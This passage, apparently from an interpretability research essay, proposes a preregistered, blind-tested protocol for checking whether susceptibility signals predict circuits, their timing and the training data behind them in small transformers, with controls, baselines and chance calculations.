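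The choice of test text also mattered. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and unseen strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testers who used only ordinary text could miss a component that matters in unusual cases.

These results come from small models and artificial tasks. Li and colleagues also knew both candidate rules before they looked for heads, and they used attention patterns, which are not a developmental signal.

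### Preregistered tests so far

In a preregistered test, researchers publish their prediction and method before seeing the results. The closest example for a measure based on loss geometry is Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, published by Goodfire. An earlier method had divided a network's weights into simple pieces. Mayner predicted that a similarity measure based on Fisher information would group these pieces into the known mechanisms better than a measure of which pieces matter on the same inputs. The prediction failed, and the second, simpler measure recovered the mechanisms. The study did not follow a signal over training or look for unknown mechanisms, but it shows that preregistration can produce a clear negative result in this area.

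In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a general three-stage procedure. Researchers register a prediction and test it blind on held-out models, then intervene on the mechanism in graded amounts, and finally check whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. A test of token groups could follow much the same order.

### The order of the test

1. **Fix the signal.** Record the model, checkpoints, components, sampler settings and every step in processing the response matrix.
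2. **Choose the token groups by a rule.** For example, list every group with at least 200 members and no known circuit, then draw 20 with a random number generator whose starting value is already public.
3. **Write down four predictions for each group.** They should cover which components matter, when they form, which tokens suffer when experimenters remove those components together, and which change to the training data would delay them.
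4. **Fix the interventions.** Choose the ablation method, the test text, the control tokens and the threshold for success.
5. **Pass the test to people who have not seen the signal.** They receive lists of tokens without being told where the lists came from.
6. **Compare the results with the sealed predictions.**

Researchers should fix the sampler's settings in advance, because the settings have already changed between studies. Baker and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and 100 draws per chain, whereas Wang and Murfet used a step size of 0.0003 and 300 draws, which they regard as sampling the same process in finer detail. They may be right, but a researcher free to choose between the two could pick whichever gave the better match. The record should also include how far the samples moved from the checkpoint and how much the model's predictions changed.

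The interventions leave as much room for choice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) preregistered 18,480 ways of analysing one well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, combining different ablation methods, metrics, thresholds and prompts. After exclusions, 15,840 remained, and a single threshold rule found no circuit in 52 per cent of them. The failure rate depended on the metric. If testers could choose their analysis after seeing what was predicted, they could confirm or reject almost any prediction.

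Independent testers would help for the same reason. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour.

The predictions must also cover more than whether the group reappears in another model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that reproducibility is only a minimum requirement, because two incompatible explanations can both be reproducible. Researchers can distinguish between them only if each specifies what should happen under new conditions.

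### A worked example for runs of spaces

Runs of spaces suit this test better than closing brackets, because ablation has already identified some of the heads involved in closing brackets. Suppose researchers train three new copies of the three-million-weight transformer, with new starting weights and data orders. The thresholds and results below are invented.

The target tokens are spaces with at least ten spacing tokens before them. Each target is matched with a control space that follows no more than two spacing tokens but comes from the same text collection, has a similar position in its sequence, and has nearly the same loss. A second set of controls comes from long runs of other characters, such as dashes, in case the heads respond to any repetition.

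For each copy, the prediction team ranks the heads by how much more strongly they express the targets than the controls, and names the top two in each layer. The testers replace head outputs with their averages and calculate the damage contrast, which is the rise in loss on the targets minus the rise on the matched controls.

There are only 784 ways to choose two heads from each layer, so the testers can try them all without knowing which set the prediction team named. The prediction succeeds in a copy if the named set has a damage contrast of at least 0.05 and ranks among the top 78 sets, roughly the top tenth. Success in at least two of the three copies would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

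Suppose removing the named heads raises the loss by 0.30 on the targets and 0.08 on the controls. The contrast is 0.22, and the prediction would succeed if few other sets of heads had a larger contrast. If the loss on the controls rose by 0.28, the contrast would be 0.02 and the prediction would fail, even though the damage to the targets was just as large. A similar rise in loss on runs of dashes would count against a mechanism specific to spaces.

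Testing the predicted timing requires a measure that doesn't use susceptibilities. The testers could take pairs of indented lines and score how much higher the model's log-probability of ending the second indentation is when it matches the first than when it is four spaces short. The prediction team would name the 5,000-step window, a tenth of training, in which this indentation score will rise fastest. Many behaviours develop early in training, so a window near the start would be easier to hit by luck. The testers should check how often unrelated behaviours change in the same window.

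For the data prediction, the team would name 5 per cent of the training tokens and predict that ignoring them delays the rise of the indentation score by at least 5,000 steps. Comparison models would ignore the same number of tokens, chosen either at random or by a simple search for long runs of spaces. If ignoring the tokens found by the search caused the same delay, the signal would not have improved the choice of data. The earlier retraining tests had no such comparisons.

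### Cheaper predictors

Susceptibilities are expensive. Wang and Murfet put the cost of analysing one checkpoint of the small transformer at about 40 million forward passes, compared with 15 million for training it from start to finish. The signal should therefore have to beat simpler methods that make their own sealed predictions:

| Predictor | Token groups | Heads | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | Occurrences of the same pair of adjacent tokens | No prediction | More common pairs first |
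| Per-token loss curves | Tokens whose loss falls at the same checkpoints | No prediction | When the group's loss falls fastest |
| Gradients | Tokens whose losses have similar gradients | Heads with the largest gradients on the group | When those gradients change most |
| Fisher trace | No prediction | Heads with the largest trace on the group | When the trace changes most |

The Fisher trace is worth including because, as Ji and colleagues point out, any LLC estimate near a trained network is a function of the Fisher information plus corrections. Only a comparison between the LLC and the Fisher trace can show whether the LLC adds anything. Gradients and the Fisher trace are the main alternatives to the signal for choosing heads. Both should use the same token groups as the signal, so that the comparison tests only the choice of heads.

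Beating chance is much easier than beating a good competing method. Suppose the signal identifies the right heads for nine groups out of 20 and gradients do so for seven, with six groups in common. Then only the signal is right on three groups, and only gradients are right on one. If the two methods were equally good, the signal would be the one that is right in at least three of four such disagreements 31 per cent of the time, so the result would give little reason to spend compute on susceptibilities.

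### The untrained network

The prediction team should run the same analysis on each model's initial weights, a control that Gordon and colleagues did not run for their clusters. The team could, for example, exclude a group from the draw if more than half of its members fall in a single group in the untrained network.

The testers can also use the untrained network to check the procedure. If they ablate heads chosen using its susceptibilities, their predictions should succeed only about as often as random guesses. A much higher success rate would mean that the signal and the ablation results both depended on something other than learning, such as the size of a head's initial weights.

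This control can't rule out every explanation based on the text, which is why the joint ablation also uses matched tokens.

### Scoring 20 groups

To judge the signal in general, researchers need results for many groups. Suppose they test 20 groups in one model, and luck alone gives each group a 10 per cent chance of a hit. The probability of at least *k* hits is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,20-j}$$

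Luck would produce two hits on average, with a 13 per cent chance of four or more, a 4 per cent chance of five or more and about a 1 per cent chance of six or more. Six hits would therefore be good evidence that the signal does better than luck.

The calculation assumes a chance rate of 10 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent, luck would produce six or more hits about one time in five. The testers should measure the rate by including decoys, randomly chosen heads that they test in the same way as the predicted ones.

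Related groups cause a similar problem. For example, Pythia-14M has several clusters of opening parentheses after function names, and the prediction may succeed or fail on all of them together. If the 20 groups were ten pairs that always gave the same result, six hits would amount to three hits in ten independent trials, and chance alone would produce at least that many 7 per cent of the time. The random draw should therefore include at most one group from each family of similar groups.

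A useful signal could still get fewer than six hits. A signal with a true hit rate of 40 per cent would reach six hits 87 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 30 per cent would do so only 58 per cent of the time. Testing more groups would reduce the risk of missing a modest but useful signal.

### Partial matches and diffuse mechanisms

Ranking sets of heads by their damage contrast already gives some credit for partial matches, because a set with three of the four most important heads would usually still do a lot of damage and rank near the top.

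In larger models, the testers can't try every set of heads and may have to compare the named heads with a circuit they have traced themselves. They should decide how many matches count as a hit based on how often random choices would do as well. If two heads are picked at random from each of two layers with eight heads each, they will include at least two of the four correct heads 25 per cent of the time, but at least three only 3 per cent of the time. A prediction should therefore need at least three correct heads to count as a hit.

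The testers should use the same checkpoint as the prediction team. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked heads changed while a circuit was forming, although the relation between their roles stayed the same. A head named correctly at one checkpoint could therefore be the wrong one a few thousand steps later, even if the prediction is still right about how the circuit works. If the prediction also gives each head a role, such as reading the length of the previous indentation, the testers can score the roles separately from the choice of heads.

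If the prediction team expects a diffuse mechanism, it should say so in advance and name a larger set of heads. The testers would remove the whole set and compare the damage contrast with the contrast from removing other sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. They could also remove heads one after another in the predicted order and check whether the contrast grows faster than it does in random orders.

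If every head contributed equally and independently, all orders would give the same result. Naming those heads would then not count as evidence for the signal, but its predictions about timing and training data still could. If the prediction team had named a quantity that the heads are supposed to represent, such as the length of the run, the testers could also change that quantity.

A failed prediction about a few heads should still count as a failure even if someone later suggests that the mechanism is diffuse. That suggestion would need its own test on another model.

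### From candidates to evidence

The number of hits matters, but so does the kind of claim researchers want to make. Under the uniform prior used earlier for known mechanisms, the results would support the following conclusions:

| Result | 5th percentile of the true hit rate | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Five hits or fewer out of 20 | 0.13 or less | No strong evidence that the signal beats luck |
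| Six hits, but no better than a cheaper predictor | 0.17 | Using the cheaper predictor |
| Six hits, and better than every cheaper predictor | 0.17 | Using the signal to propose candidates |
| 14 hits, with most timing and data predictions also correct | 0.51 | Treating a new group as probably reflecting a mechanism, and checking it before relying on it |
| 18 hits, repeated in several models and with diffuse mechanisms included | 0.73 or more | Treating a similar new group as evidence of a mechanism without further checks |

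The second and third rows have the same number of hits, so the signal's value there depends entirely on how well the competition did. Some of the six hits would also be lucky. If luck gives a 10 per cent chance of a hit where the signal has found nothing, an observed rate of 30 per cent implies that the signal found something real in about 22 per cent of groups, or four or five of the 20, though we couldn't tell which ones from the score alone. That is a good rate for proposing candidates, since experimenters could expect to find a real mechanism in about one in five of the groups they investigated.

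Some uses would need an even higher standard than the one in the last row. To be 95 per cent sure that the hit rate exceeded 90 per cent, researchers would need 28 hits in 28 independent groups. Even then, the result would apply only to groups like those in the draw. Successful predictions about brackets and spaces in small transformers would be weak evidence that the method works for groups related to reasoning or deception in a much larger model.
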